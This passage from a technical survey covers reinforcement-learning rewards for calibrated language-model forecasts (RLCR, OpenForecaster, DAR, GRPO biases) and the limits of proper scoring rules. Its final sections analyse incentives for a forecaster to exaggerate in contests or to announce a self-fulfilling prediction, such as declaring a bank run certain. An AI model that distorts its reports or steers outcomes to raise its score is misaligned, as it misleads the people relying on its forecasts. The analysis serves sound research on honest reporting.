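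On HotpotQA, RLCR removed nearly all the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. The abstention result fits the theory, since training with a single threshold at 50% gives the model little information about the rest of the scale. On mathematics problems, RLCR reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with about the same accuracy. The gains were smaller for a newer model, Qwen3-8B, whose error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.36 to 0.23. An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still large, so a user can't assume that confidences learned on one kind of question will be reliable on another.

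Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from the analysis of its uncertainty that the model writes before it states a confidence. RLCR without the analysis still achieved an error of 0.09, while asking the correctness-trained model for such an analysis reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Researchers disagree about whether one training run should teach both accuracy and calibration. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that the updates for the two conflict and proposes separating them. Damani and colleagues suspect that the two help each other. When they trained only the analysis and confidence of a model that had already learned to answer, its calibration error was 0.08, worse than RLCR's 0.03. The two runs started from different models, though, which may account for some of the difference.

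### OpenForecaster

HotpotQA's answers already exist, so the uncertainty comes from missing paragraphs. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kind of reward to real forecasts. Its 8-billion-parameter model, OpenForecaster, answers questions about the news with a short phrase, usually a name or place, and a probability.

Training required far more questions than people had written for forecasting sites. A language model read about 248,000 news articles and wrote up to three questions from each. A second model discarded invalid questions and chose the best remaining one per article. More than 40% of the chosen questions contained the answer, so the second model rewrote them and a program removed any that still did. About 52,000 of the 745,000 questions remained. Training on the unfiltered questions made the forecasting model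 worse.

Chandak and colleagues compared three rewards on 207 validation questions. Rewarding correctness alone made the model so overconfident that it scored worse than if it had always stated zero confidence. The RLCR reward, which they call the Brier score, improved both accuracy and calibration, but the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of its samples. Adding a second point for a correct answer reduced this to about 4% and gave the highest accuracy, with an equally good Brier score.

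Under RLCR, a model gains little by guessing instead of answering "Unknown". A guess with a 5% chance of being right, reported with 5% confidence, has an expected reward of 0.05² = 0.0025, compared with 0 for "Unknown". That difference favors guessing but is too small to teach the model much about hard questions. With the extra point for a correct answer, the expected reward for a guess with probability q of being right rises from q² to q + q², or 0.0525 in this example. The best confidence to report is still q, because the extra point doesn't depend on the reported confidence.

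The final training run used this reward for questions with free-text answers and the ordinary Brier score for 2,000 yes-or-no questions. It left out GRPO's division. For each forecast, the model could read up to five passages from articles published at least a month before the answer was due. On 302 test questions from other news outlets, covering May to August 2025, it had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b, which is about fifteen times its size. It named the right answer about 33% of the time, more often than the much larger Qwen3-235B but less often than some other large models. With so few questions, differences of a few percentage points could be due to chance.

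In a smaller comparison, training on 20,000 free-text questions raised accuracy on such questions from 19.3% to 22.4% but didn't improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Training on yes-or-no questions alone had roughly the opposite effect, and a mixture of the two gave the best compromise.

### The answers the model doesn't give

One of the questions asked which country would face a new 25% US tariff by July 30, 2025, and the correct answer was India. Before training, the model's answer was South Korea with 85% confidence, which scored −0.72. Late in training, its answer was China with 30% confidence, which scored −0.09. Its reasoning included India as another possible target, but its forecast didn't show how much of the other 70% was for India.

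None of these rewards requires a forecaster to report how it divides the remaining probability among other answers. A forecaster who gives A a 60% chance and B 40% reports "A, 60%", and so does one who gives A 60% and forty other candidates 1% each. Both expect a reward of 0.36 under RLCR, though only the first has a reason to prepare for B. Chandak and colleagues derive their reward from Brier's original multi-class score by treating every unnamed answer as having zero probability. They acknowledge that this is technically incorrect and that a forecaster should ideally report all its guesses.

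Drawing more samples from the model is an unreliable way to recover the other answers. If training succeeds completely, the model gives its most probable answer every time, so further samples provide no information about the rest.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards a list of three different answers, each with its own confidence. The model earns a point for each right answer and loses the average squared error of the three confidences. The best report is the three most probable answers with honest probabilities. On a medical dataset where several diagnoses can be right at once, this model found 0.77 correct diagnoses per patient, compared with 0.65 in three samples from a model trained with ordinary RLCR. But its first answer was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the RLCR model.

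On HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, the model's three answers included the right one only 27% of the time, so calibrated confidences would usually have added up to much less than 100%. Puri and colleagues found that the model still tended to make them add up to 100%, and training didn't correct this. The calibration error for its first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the model that gave only one answer.

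## 2026: forecasting numbers by reinforcement learning

Many forecasting questions, such as how many days late a building will be finished, have numeric answers. The simplest way to train a language model on them is to have each rollout end in one number and use the negative of its error as the reward. Training on each number's own error removes the variation among answers sampled for the same question, so a user can't use that variation to gauge the model's uncertainty.

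### Why the samples collapse

Suppose a construction delay has a 40% chance of lasting 10 days, a 30% chance of lasting 20 and a 30% chance of lasting 100, and a model's rollouts at first give these three forecasts in the same proportions. If the rollouts never give any other number, training on squared error leads them all to give 20, which has the lowest expected squared error of the three. Once some rollouts give the mean, 40, training reinforces that forecast instead, and eventually nearly every rollout gives it. Under absolute error, nearly every rollout ends up giving the median, 20.

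The same thing happens with any reward that depends only on a rollout's own number and the outcome. The model's expected reward is then an average over the numbers it samples, so varying its answer can't score higher than always giving the number with the highest expected reward. By contrast, training on the likelihood of past outcomes gives samples that are spread like the outcomes.

Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, measured the collapse in a 4-billion-parameter model whose tasks include predicting how much memory a Python program will use. The model's samples for one program had a standard deviation of about 2,070 bytes after supervised training on the correct numbers, and 0.002 bytes after reinforcement learning with a squared-error reward.

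A penalty for moving away from the original model leaves some spread in the model's reports, but not the right amount. If the original model favored no particular number, the penalty's coefficient alone determines how widely the best policy spreads its reports, as with probabilities under the Brier score. The spread is then the same whether the outcome is nearly certain or very uncertain.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can also change the number the samples collapse to. When the rollouts cluster near 40 days, the differences between their squared errors grow in proportion to the outcome's distance from 40. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels that distance and leaves only the direction, so an outcome of 10 or 20 days pulls the rollouts down as hard as an outcome of 100 pulls them up. Since the short delays have a combined probability of 70%, the cluster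 drifts down towards the median, even though the reward is squared error.

### Writing the distribution down

One remedy is to have each rollout output several numbers that describe the whole forecast distribution. The rollouts can then all give the same answer without any loss of information about uncertainty.

The rollout could list quantiles, and the reward could be minus the sum of their quantile losses. *Reading the Room with AI* (2026) scores forecasts of economic growth this way, using 19 quantiles from 5% to 95%, and notes that the sum approximates the CRPS. For the construction delay, nine quantiles from 10% to 90% have a total expected loss of 96 days. Multiplying this by 0.2, twice the spacing between levels, gives 19.2 days, which is the honest forecast's expected CRPS. The match is exact here only because the quantiles change at levels on the grid.

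With two quantiles, the sum becomes a score for an interval. Robert Winkler proposed the *interval score* in 1972. For an 80% interval, it is the width plus ten times the distance by which the outcome misses the interval. The honest interval for the delay, 10 to 100 days, has an expected score of 90. A narrower interval of 10 to 20 days has a worse expected score, 10 + 0.3 × 10 × 80 = 250.

Rewarding only coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the intervals, would fail because an infinitely wide interval always contains the answer, as *QuantSightBench* (2026) points out. The benchmark computes the interval score on the logarithms of forecasts and outcomes, so that questions with answers in the millions don't dominate the score. Taking logarithms doesn't change which quantiles are best, but it changes which misses are penalized most. A forecast of 20 for an outcome of 10 then gets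 the same penalty as a forecast of 2 million for an outcome of 1 million.

*LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) suggests that language models give intervals that are too narrow because each query may draw on only part of the model's distribution. In forecasting a delay, one rollout might be based only on late paperwork and give 10 to 20 days, while another is based on a bankrupt supplier and gives 80 to 120. A reward on the stated quantiles should correct this in principle, because it scores both rollouts against the actual delay, and an interval that covers only one scenario will often miss it.

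Another option is to divide the range into bins and ask the model for a probability for each. The log score and the Brier score don't reward probability placed in bins near the correct one, but a version of the CRPS for ordered bins does.

A floor under the log score, such as the 0.1% that Ye and colleagues used, is also more dangerous with bins, because a forecast over many bins can contain many small probabilities. If forty bins each have a 0.2% chance, the model gets a better expected score by giving them all zero and raising the probabilities of the other bins, which hides a total chance of 8%.

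The rollout could also state the center and width of a curve, scored by the log score or the CRPS. This takes few words, but the curve may have the wrong shape. For the construction delay, the bell curve with the best expected log score has a mean of 40 days and a standard deviation of 39.5 days. It gives a 16% chance of finishing early, which is impossible. Combining several curves fits better, but under the log score it can let the model raise its reward without forecasting better. If the records are in whole days, the model can put a very thin spike at exactly 10 days. As the spike narrows, the density at 10 days grows without limit, and so does the reward when the recorded delay is 10 days. Scoring the probability of the whole day, from 9.5 to 10.5, prevents this.

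### Eight bins for the speed of a program

*GPU Forecasters*, by Khan, Chen and colleagues, tested rewards for binned forecasts. Programs that search for faster GPU code generate thousands of candidates, and timing each one on a GPU is slow. The forecasting model reads a reference program and a candidate, reasons briefly, and gives probabilities for eight ranges of relative speed, from much slower than the reference to more than four times as fast. Except at the ends, each range covers speeds about 1.4 times those in the range before.

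Khan and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of the model in the news-question experiments, with three rewards. The first gave 1 point for naming the correct range and nothing otherwise. The other two added to this either 1 minus the Brier score or 1 minus the CRPS of all eight probabilities. The model can't choose its own question here, unlike when it names its own answer, so the expected value of both combined rewards is highest when it forecasts honestly and names the most probable range.

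They tested the models on 480 candidates for six tasks. To measure usefulness, they ranked the candidates by their expected speed under the model, timed only a top share ranging from 1% to 50%, and compared the fastest program in that share with the fastest of all the candidates. The forecast error is the average absolute difference between the speed representing the predicted range and the measured speed, expressed as a multiple of the reference speed.

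| Reward | Share of best speed found | Calibration error | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 82.9% | 0.441 | **0.643** |
| Correct range | 81.6% | 0.410 | 0.761 |
| Correct range and CRPS | 81.8% | 0.416 | 0.743 |
| Correct range and Brier | **84.9%** | **0.335** | 0.773 |

The Brier reward improved calibration most, though a calibration error of 0.335 is still large. With this reward, the model's confidence also became a better indicator of the size of its errors, whereas training on the correct range alone led the model to assign high confidence to some candidates that it got badly wrong. The gain of two percentage points in the first column is weak evidence, since the untrained model's results varied by nearly four points between repeats.

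The columns of the table also have different targets. The reward for the correct range favors the most probable range, ranking by expected speed uses the mean, and the median gives the lowest forecast error. This mismatch may partly explain why the forecast error rose under all three rewards.

Khan and colleagues had expected the CRPS to do better than the Brier score because it takes the order of the ranges into account. It didn't, and their scaling may explain why. Suppose two neighboring ranges are equally likely, but the model puts all its probability on one of them. Splitting the probability evenly between them would improve the expected Brier score by 0.25, but their CRPS by only 0.036, a seventh as much, because they divide the CRPS by seven to keep it between 0 and 1. The CRPS term may therefore have been too small to matter next to a correctness reward of 0 or 1, which would fit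 the small difference between the runs with and without it. A larger weight would be worth testing before ruling out the CRPS.

A full search with the Brier-trained model generated four times as many candidate programs as an ordinary search but timed only the most promising quarter, so both used the same number of GPU measurements. The search with the model found a faster program on three of the six tasks, tied on one, and did 5% and 7% worse on the other two. No search used the untrained model, so this comparison tests whether using forecasts helps, but not whether training the model to make them does.

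### A bot that did better on numbers

The April 2026 LessWrong post *scaffolding vs reinforcement finetuning for ai forecasting* used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train o4-mini on 979 examples from 344 real forecasting questions, about a fifth of them numeric. Metaculus's baseline score, a log score on which an uninformed forecast earns 0, made up 60% of the reward. The other 40% was a grade for the reasoning, meant to discourage the model from memorizing outcomes. Such a grade can interfere with honest reporting if the grader favors arguments with confident conclusions.

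In a Metaculus tournament in autumn 2025, the bot averaged 14.59 points on nine numeric questions, compared with 9.25 for a simpler bot using the ordinary o4-mini. On 26 yes-or-no questions, the bot averaged −0.70 and the simpler bot 2.40. The simpler bot did better overall, averaging 4.16 points compared with 3.23.

The difference between question types may well be chance, because a single question can shift the total by a similar amount. The lead on numeric questions adds up to 48 points and the deficit on yes-or-no questions to 81, while one yes-or-no question scored +77 points and another −62. On the question that scored −62, the bot found many law firms' accounts of a new rule on tax credits and gave a 74% chance of "yes". But the question was whether other forecasters would raise their estimate within two weeks, and they didn't.

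The bots differed in design as well as training. The fine-tuned one used three teams of researchers and forecasters, whose answers another program combined, while the simpler one took the median of five forecasts. As the author acknowledges, the test can't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the surrounding system, so it gives little reason to think that reinforcement learning works better for numbers than for yes-or-no questions.

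### Scoring the rollouts as one distribution

Park and colleagues let each rollout give a single number but score all the rollouts on a question together. Their *Distribution-Aware Reward* (DAR) treats the K numbers as a forecast distribution in which each has probability 1/K, and uses minus its CRPS:

set score = −(average distance from the rollouts to the outcome) + ½ × (average distance between two rollouts)

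The second average runs over all K² pairs, including each rollout paired with itself. Each rollout's reward is the set score minus the score the set would have without that rollout. If every rollout received the set score itself, all the rewards in the group would be equal, and subtracting their mean would reduce them all to zero.

In the paper's example, three rollouts predict 3, 4 and 8, and the outcome is 5. The average distance to the outcome is 2. The average distance between rollouts is 20/9, counting each rollout's zero distance to itself. The set score is therefore −2 plus half of 20/9, or about −0.89. Removing the 3 would lower the score to −1, and removing the 4 or the 8 instead would lower it to −1.25.

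| Rollout | Minus its squared error | Credit | Credit minus the group's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −4 | 0.11 | −0.17 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| 8 | −9 | 0.36 | 0.08 |

The 8 has the largest error, but it gets as much credit as the 4 because it is the only rollout above the outcome. The 3 gets little credit because the 4 is also below the outcome and is closer to it. Training on these credits makes 8 more likely and 3 less likely, whereas a squared-error reward would make 8 much less likely.

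### What subtracting the group mean does to spread

In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues show that subtracting the group's mean reward, which is harmless for ordinary rewards, can distort rewards that depend on the whole group.

Consider a simpler design than DAR. Each rollout's reward is minus its distance from the outcome, plus half its average distance from the other rollouts. Averaged over the group, this is the fair version of the CRPS, so it looks like a sound reward. Moving one rollout away from the rest raises its own bonus and raises the others' bonuses by the same total amount. But the group mean contains the others' bonuses, so subtracting it counts the benefit to them against the rollout that caused it. Gao and colleagues prove that the bonus keeps only this fraction of its proper weight:

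(K − 2) / (2(K − 1))

The fraction is zero for two rollouts, one third for four and 0.45 for twelve, and it never reaches one half. It is zero for two rollouts because both get the same bonus for being different, and subtracting the mean cancels it.

They confirmed the effect by training Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, to answer survey questions in the same proportions as the people of a given country. The reward favored common answers and penalized answers that another rollout had also given. Before training, the squared error between the model's proportions and the real ones was 0.20. Training with two rollouts per question raised it to 0.49, because the model gave the majority answer almost every time. With four or eight rollouts per question, the error fell to 0.18.

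The proposed solution, Team-GRPO, reduced the error to about 0.08 for all three group sizes. It credits each rollout with K times the change it makes to the group's average reward, and doesn't subtract the group mean afterwards. For a set score, this credit is K times DAR's. For a symmetric bonus such as distance, multiplying the bonus by the right factor also works, except with two rollouts, where no factor is large enough.

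Park and colleagues do subtract the mean, because they put their credits into the standard GRPO program. What happens to the spread then? Write S for the score of the full set and S₋ₖ for its score without rollout k. Then

credit of rollout k = S − S₋ₖ

credit minus the group's mean = (average of S₋ⱼ over all rollouts j) − S₋ₖ

The full score S cancels out. The last term, S₋ₖ, doesn't depend on rollout k's number, so it has no effect on the average update. The remaining term is the average score of the smaller sets, so the update improves the expected score of a set of K − 1 rollouts instead of K.

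A smaller set still rewards spread, though slightly too little. The average distance between rollouts includes each rollout's distance from itself, which is zero, and this lowers the average. In a set of K − 1, spread gets (K − 2)/(K − 1) of its proper weight, which is 10/11 for the twelve rollouts that Park and colleagues used. With two rollouts, each smaller set contains only one number, so spread is not rewarded at all.

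To see how much this matters, call the remaining weight c. The best share of samples at or below any number x is then

½ + (true probability of at most x − ½) / c

with anything below 0 counting as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. For the construction delay and twelve rollouts, this gives the following samples:

| Reward, with the group mean subtracted | 10 days | 20 days | 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
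| Exact CRPS | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Leave-one-out credit | 39% | 33% | 28% |
| Own distance with a spread bonus | 28% | 66% | 6% |
| Own distance only | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Leave-one-out credit therefore avoids most of the problem, but the forecasts miss the extreme tails. For a continuous quantity, the best policy with twelve rollouts would never sample the lowest 4.5% or the highest 4.5% of the true distribution, and the range covering the middle 90% of its samples would contain the outcome only 82% of the time.

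Leaving out the pairs that match a rollout with itself would restore the full weight whenever the group has at least three rollouts. *Reinforcement-Aligned Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Discrete Tokens* (2026) uses this fair version with two forecasts at a time to fine-tune a weather model. Two are enough because it passes approximate gradients of the score back through the forecasts, so there is no group mean to subtract.

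### The division again

Park and colleagues also divided the credits in each group by their standard deviation. They considered this useful because the same settings then worked for quantities measured in milliseconds and in bytes. But the standard deviation depends on the outcome, so this division brings back the bias it caused in yes-or-no forecasts.

Suppose the samples in a large group already match the true distribution of the construction delay, which is 40% for 10 days, 30% for 20 days and 30% for 100 days. Apart from a common factor, the standard deviation of the credits is about 26 when the actual delay is 10 days, 20 when it is 20 days and 54 when it is 100 days. Dividing the credits by these standard deviations gives the 100-day delay much less influence on training than its probability warrants. The effective target becomes 43%, 41% and 16%. If the samples move to that target,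 the next target gives 100 days only 8%.

This calculation ignores random variation within a group of twelve, so the shift in practice could be larger or smaller. It is still a reason to drop the division, as other forecasting projects have done. The program could put bytes and milliseconds on the same scale by dividing by a typical value for each task, fixed before training. That divisor doesn't depend on the outcome, so it doesn't change the incentive.

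### What the new reward achieved

Park and colleagues compared DAR with supervised training and with a squared-error reward on five tasks. The model predicted memory use, the running time of GPU programs, and three properties of molecules written as strings of letters and symbols. Each final prediction was the average of 32 samples. The table shows how well the predictions ranked the test cases for programs (higher is better) and the root mean squared error for molecules (lower is better).

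| Task | Supervised training | Squared-error reward | DAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | 0.61 | 0.60 | **0.66** |
| Memory use | 0.93 | 0.92 | **0.96** |
| Solubility | 0.881 | 0.878 | **0.871** |
| Hydration energy | 2.755 | 2.561 | **2.360** |
| Lipophilicity | 0.820 | 0.822 | **0.776** |

The improvements were statistically significant on every task except solubility. Squared error already targets the mean, but Park and colleagues suggest that rewarding spread improves the average because the errors of samples on both sides of the answer partly cancel. The division may also have made the squared-error reward less effective by pulling its samples towards the median. On the molecules, specialized models that use the three-dimensional structure were still clearly more accurate.

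Two other results fit the calculation about group size. The ranking score for running time was 0.59 with four rollouts, where the spread keeps two thirds of its weight. That was no better than supervised training. The score was 0.65 with eight rollouts and 0.66 with 12 or 24. Adding a variance bonus to the squared-error reward gave 0.59, but subtracting the group mean would have removed at least half of the bonus, so this isn't a fair test of whether rewarding spread directly can work.

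The next table shows the CRPS, where lower is better, and the standard deviation of the samples in each task's own units.

| Task | CRPS, supervised | CRPS, squared error | CRPS, DAR | Spread, supervised | Spread, squared error | Spread, DAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | **0.307** | 0.411 | 0.339 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Memory use | 0.071 | 0.072 | **0.070** | 2,070 | 0.002 | 303 |
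| Solubility | 0.307 | 0.296 | **0.279** | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.255 |
| Hydration energy | 0.460 | 0.478 | **0.420** | 0.317 | 0.179 | 0.311 |
| Lipophilicity | 0.505 | 0.561 | **0.498** | 0.219 | 0.056 | 0.128 |

The squared-error reward gave the narrowest samples on every task, and DAR kept much more of the spread. For running time, however, DAR's samples were too narrow for the hardest cases, and supervised training had the better CRPS. Park and colleagues found that DAR moves slightly ahead if they leave out the worst 2% of cases, but those are the cases where a forecaster's uncertainty matters most.

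They also checked how often 90% intervals contained the correct number. Averaged over the five tasks, the gap between the actual share and 0.90 was 0.03 for DAR, 0.15 for supervised training and 0.42 for the squared-error reward. Before this test, they rescaled the spread of each model's samples to fit the data, so the result supports the claim that DAR's samples vary more on harder cases, but not that their original spread is correct. Rescaling can't widen the squared-error model's intervals where its samples are all the same, because their spread is zero.

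Another measurement suggests that the raw samples for running time were too narrow. With DAR, the twelve rollouts fell on both sides of the correct number in 53.6% of cases, up from 37.7% with the squared-error reward. If the rollouts and the correct number came from the same distribution, the correct number would be equally likely to take any of the thirteen places in order of size, so the rollouts would fall on both sides of it 11 times in 13, or about 85% of the time. The missing weight on spread lowers this to about 77%, which explains only part of the gap. The division could account for some of the rest.

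None of these tasks involves predicting future events. A molecule's solubility is a fixed quantity, so the spread of the samples reflects the model's uncertainty, and with perfect training every sample would equal the correct number. The model also answered without reasoning. When Park and colleagues let it reason before predicting solubility, its error rose and its samples varied less. DAR is promising but untested on news questions, where a model has to weigh evidence before it answers.

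## Where a proper score stops protecting honesty

A strictly proper score makes honest reporting the best strategy only if the forecaster wants the highest expected score and can't influence the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) notes that John McCarthy stated the second condition as an assumption in 1956. Contests break the first condition, and a forecast can break the second if people act on it.

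### Contests with one prize

Suppose Ann and Bob each forecast the same event, and whoever gets the better Brier score wins a prize. Ann believes the event has an 80% chance and expects Bob to report 90%. If she reports 80%, she beats him only if the event doesn't happen, so she has a 20% chance of winning. If she reports 95%, she beats him whenever the event happens, so her chance rises to 80%. Exaggerating worsens her expected Brier score from 0.16 to 0.1825, but the prize depends only on whose score is better.

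The example comes from *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021), which also describes a real case. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the data science site Kaggle to predict the games of a college basketball tournament. He modeled both the games and the entries his competitors were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize.

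Contests distort single-number forecasts too. If a quantity is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, its mean and median are both 0.5. If three forecasters know this and all report 0.5, each has a one in three chance of winning. A forecaster who reports 0.49 instead has the closest forecast, and wins, whenever the outcome is below 0.495, which is almost half the time.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a deterministic rule for picking the winner can make honesty strictly better than every alternative. A forecaster can choose among infinitely many probabilities, but there are only finitely many ways to assign a winner to each outcome, so some different reports must lead to the same winner under every outcome.

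Their remedy is a lottery. With n forecasters and a score of 1 minus the squared error,

chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

These chances always add up to 1. Ann can't change the others' average, so her chance of winning depends on her report only through her own proper score. If Bob reports 90%, Ann expects to win 50.5% of the time by reporting 80% and 49.4% of the time by reporting 95%. A lottery that divided each score by the sum of all the scores would not work, because the sum depends on the outcome. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards fails for the same reason.

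The lottery's drawback is that skill hardly affects who wins. With n entrants, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, which is 2% when n is 100. If one of those 100 entrants forecasts perfectly and the others have an average squared error of 0.2, the perfect forecaster wins 1.2% of the time and each of the others about 1%. For a single event with two forecasters, Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no truthful contest is better at picking the more accurate one.

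With many events, the organizer can hold one lottery per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Honest reporting is still the best strategy if the forecasters regard the events as unrelated. The most accurate forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100% as the number of events grows, but it can rise slowly. In the example with 100 entrants, the perfect forecaster would need about 15,000 events, by a rough calculation, to have an even chance of winning.

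### Forecasting platforms

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a contest with ten yes-or-no questions and 35 forecasters. Some skilled forecasters reported what they believed. Others, equally skilled, changed their forecast closest to 50% to 0 or 100% at random. Over 10,000 runs, the forecasters who gambled on one question reached the top five most often. The honest skilled forecasters reached it least often, behind even the unskilled ones, whose large errors sometimes improved their scores by chance. Adding more questions reduces the effect, because luck matters less.

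Sempere and Lawsen also found a flaw in the score itself on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The site averaged each forecaster's Brier score over the time a question was open, and a question closed early if the event happened. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening at the halfway point and can't happen later. If it happens, the forecast from the first half makes up the whole score. If it doesn't, the same forecast makes up only half, and the forecaster can earn a perfect score for the second half by reporting zero. With x as the report for the first half,

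expected score = 0.6 × (1 − x)² + 0.4 × ½ × x²

The expected score is lowest at x = 75%, where it is 0.15, compared with 0.168 for the honest 60%. The site could fix this by weighting each score by the share of the scheduled period for which the question was open. The first half would then count equally whether or not the question closed early, and 60% would be the best report. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew of the problem and that its separate platform for professional forecasters used a proper score.

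Such a flaw can influence forecasters even if they don't notice it. Those who happen to exaggerate rise in the rankings, and others learn from their own scores that exaggeration works. Contests also discourage forecasters from sharing information, because helping a rival forecast better lowers their own chance of winning a prize. Sempere and Lawsen suggest paying forecasters partly for the accuracy of the group's combined forecast. This works only if the organizer pays forecasters directly according to their scores, so the total cost isn't known in advance.

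### Group means and ranks in training

Reinforcement learning with GRPO also compares forecasts with one another, because it subtracts the group's mean reward from each forecast's reward. The size of each loss still counts, so this doesn't create the incentives of a contest. The lottery for Ann and Bob rewards honest forecasts for the same reason, although it subtracts the other forecaster's score.

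Rewarding rank creates a contest. Suppose three rollouts report 60%, 70% and 80% for an event with a 70% chance, and the program rewards only the best score. The report of 80% wins whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. The report of 60% wins the other 30%, and the honest report never wins. A developer who trains many versions of a model and keeps the one that tops a short leaderboard is also running a contest, even if each version was trained with a proper score.

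### When the forecast changes the outcome

Suppose drivers fill their tanks when they hear that fuel may run short, so the chance of a shortage is 52.5% plus a quarter of the chance the forecaster announces. If the forecaster announces 70%, the chance is exactly 70%, and no other announcement matches the chance it produces. A report that does match is called a *fixed point*, and *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses this as the standard of honesty for forecasts that influence outcomes.

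| Announced chance | Actual chance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 0.250 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.210 |
| 80% | 72.5% | **0.205** |
| 90% | 75% | 0.210 |
| 100% | 77.5% | 0.225 |

The best-scoring announcement is 80%, which is 7.5 points too high. It scores better than an accurate announcement because it makes a shortage more likely, and events are easier to predict when their probability is further from 50%. Up to 80%, this gain outweighs the penalty for inaccuracy. With the log score, the best announcement is about 77%, and the actual chance is then about 72%.

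Savage's convex curve G gives the general condition. If f(x) is the chance that results from announcing x, the forecaster's expected reward is G(x) + G′(x) × (f(x) − x), and its slope is

G″(x) × (f(x) − x) + G′(x) × f′(x)

The first term pulls the report towards the actual chance. The second rewards the forecaster for changing the outcome, and it grows with f′(x), the forecaster's influence. The slope is zero at the best report, unless that report is 0 or 1, so

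x − f(x) = f′(x) × G′(x) / G″(x)

The left side is zero at a fixed point, so a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 can be the best report only if the forecaster has no influence there or the curve is flat there. For squared error, the curve is flat only at 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best report is almost never a fixed point.

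The condition also limits the error. Under squared error, the gap between the announced and actual chances is at most half the forecaster's greatest influence. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, an earlier online post by Treutlein and Hudson on the same problem, gives a limit of 0.22 times that influence under the log score. If raising the forecast by 100 percentage points would change the chance by one point, the error under squared error is at most half a point. Most forecasts of elections or earthquakes probably have less influence than that, so other errors will matter far more.

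The problem is more serious when people react strongly, because there may then be several fixed points. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, a newspaper's AI forecasts a run on a bank, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run is

f(x) = x − 1.5 × (x − 0.1) × (x − 0.6) × (x − 0.9)

The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. The expected Brier score is 0.09 for announcing 10% or 90% and 0.24 for announcing 60%. Announcing 100% makes the chance of a run 94.6% and gives the best expected score, 0.054. At the low end, the best announcement is about 3%, which makes the chance 8% and gives an expected score of 0.078. A forecaster who wanted only the best Brier score would therefore declare the run certain and very probably cause it, even though a truthful forecast of 10% was available. The result is similar under the log score, where the best announcement is about 97%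 and the actual chance is then 94%.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes in randomly generated worlds where the probabilities depended on the forecast. In 948 cases, the average Euclidean distance between the best-scoring forecast and the actual probabilities was 0.10. The worlds were artificial, and their probabilities often changed strongly in response to the forecast, so this result is weak evidence of how large the errors would be in practice.

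### Can a different score help?

For yes-or-no events, a score with an exponential curve G can make the error as small as the designer likes, because G′(x)/G″(x) is the same small number everywhere. But such a score weights accuracy very unevenly. To keep the error within one point when the influence is at most a quarter, as in the fuel example, it has to penalize a small mistake near 90% about 22,000 times as heavily as the same mistake near 50%. A model trained on this score might learn almost nothing about events near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score with such a guarantee has this kind of imbalance. For three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small.

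The exponential score also favors some fixed points over others. Its curve always rises, so in the bank example it favors 90% over 10%. A reader of Treutlein and Hudson's post asked whether a score could have a flat curve, so that predictable outcomes earned no more than unpredictable ones. A flat curve would remove the incentive to influence the outcome, but also the incentive to be honest, because a strictly proper score needs a curve that bends.

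To avoid this, Boeken and colleagues propose going beyond ordinary scores and directly estimating the gap between the forecast and the actual probabilities, without the part of the loss that comes from unpredictability. For a yes-or-no event, two independent outcomes y₁ and y₂ under the same forecast would be enough, because (x − y₁) × (x − y₂) averages (x − f(x))², where x is the forecast and f(x) is the actual probability under that forecast. Every fixed point then has an expected loss of zero. This could work for a forecast that many separate towns receive, but not for an election, which happens only once.

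*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that proper scores can reward manipulation. It constructs a simple class of scores that discourages manipulation in a model where audits are possible.

### Training without a reason to influence

Another remedy changes how the model learns. In the fuel example, suppose the forecaster starts at 50%, observes that shortages then happen 65% of the time, and announces 65% next time. The chance of a shortage becomes 68.75%, and repeating the process leads to 70%. The forecaster matches the latest frequency each time without considering how its new announcement will change that frequency. Treutlein and Hudson show in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that ordinary gradient training has the same effect when it adjusts the report while treating the outcome as given. Under suitable conditions, it settles at a fixed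 point that depends on where it started. The model therefore doesn't select the most predictable world, but it could still end up at the 90% chance of a bank run.

Training with policy gradients on live outcomes can restore the incentive to influence those outcomes. It reinforces whichever forecasts earned high rewards, including rewards that came from changing the outcome, so in the fuel example it would push the model toward forecasting 80%. The language models described earlier were trained on questions whose outcomes were already settled, so their training never rewarded them for influencing outcomes.

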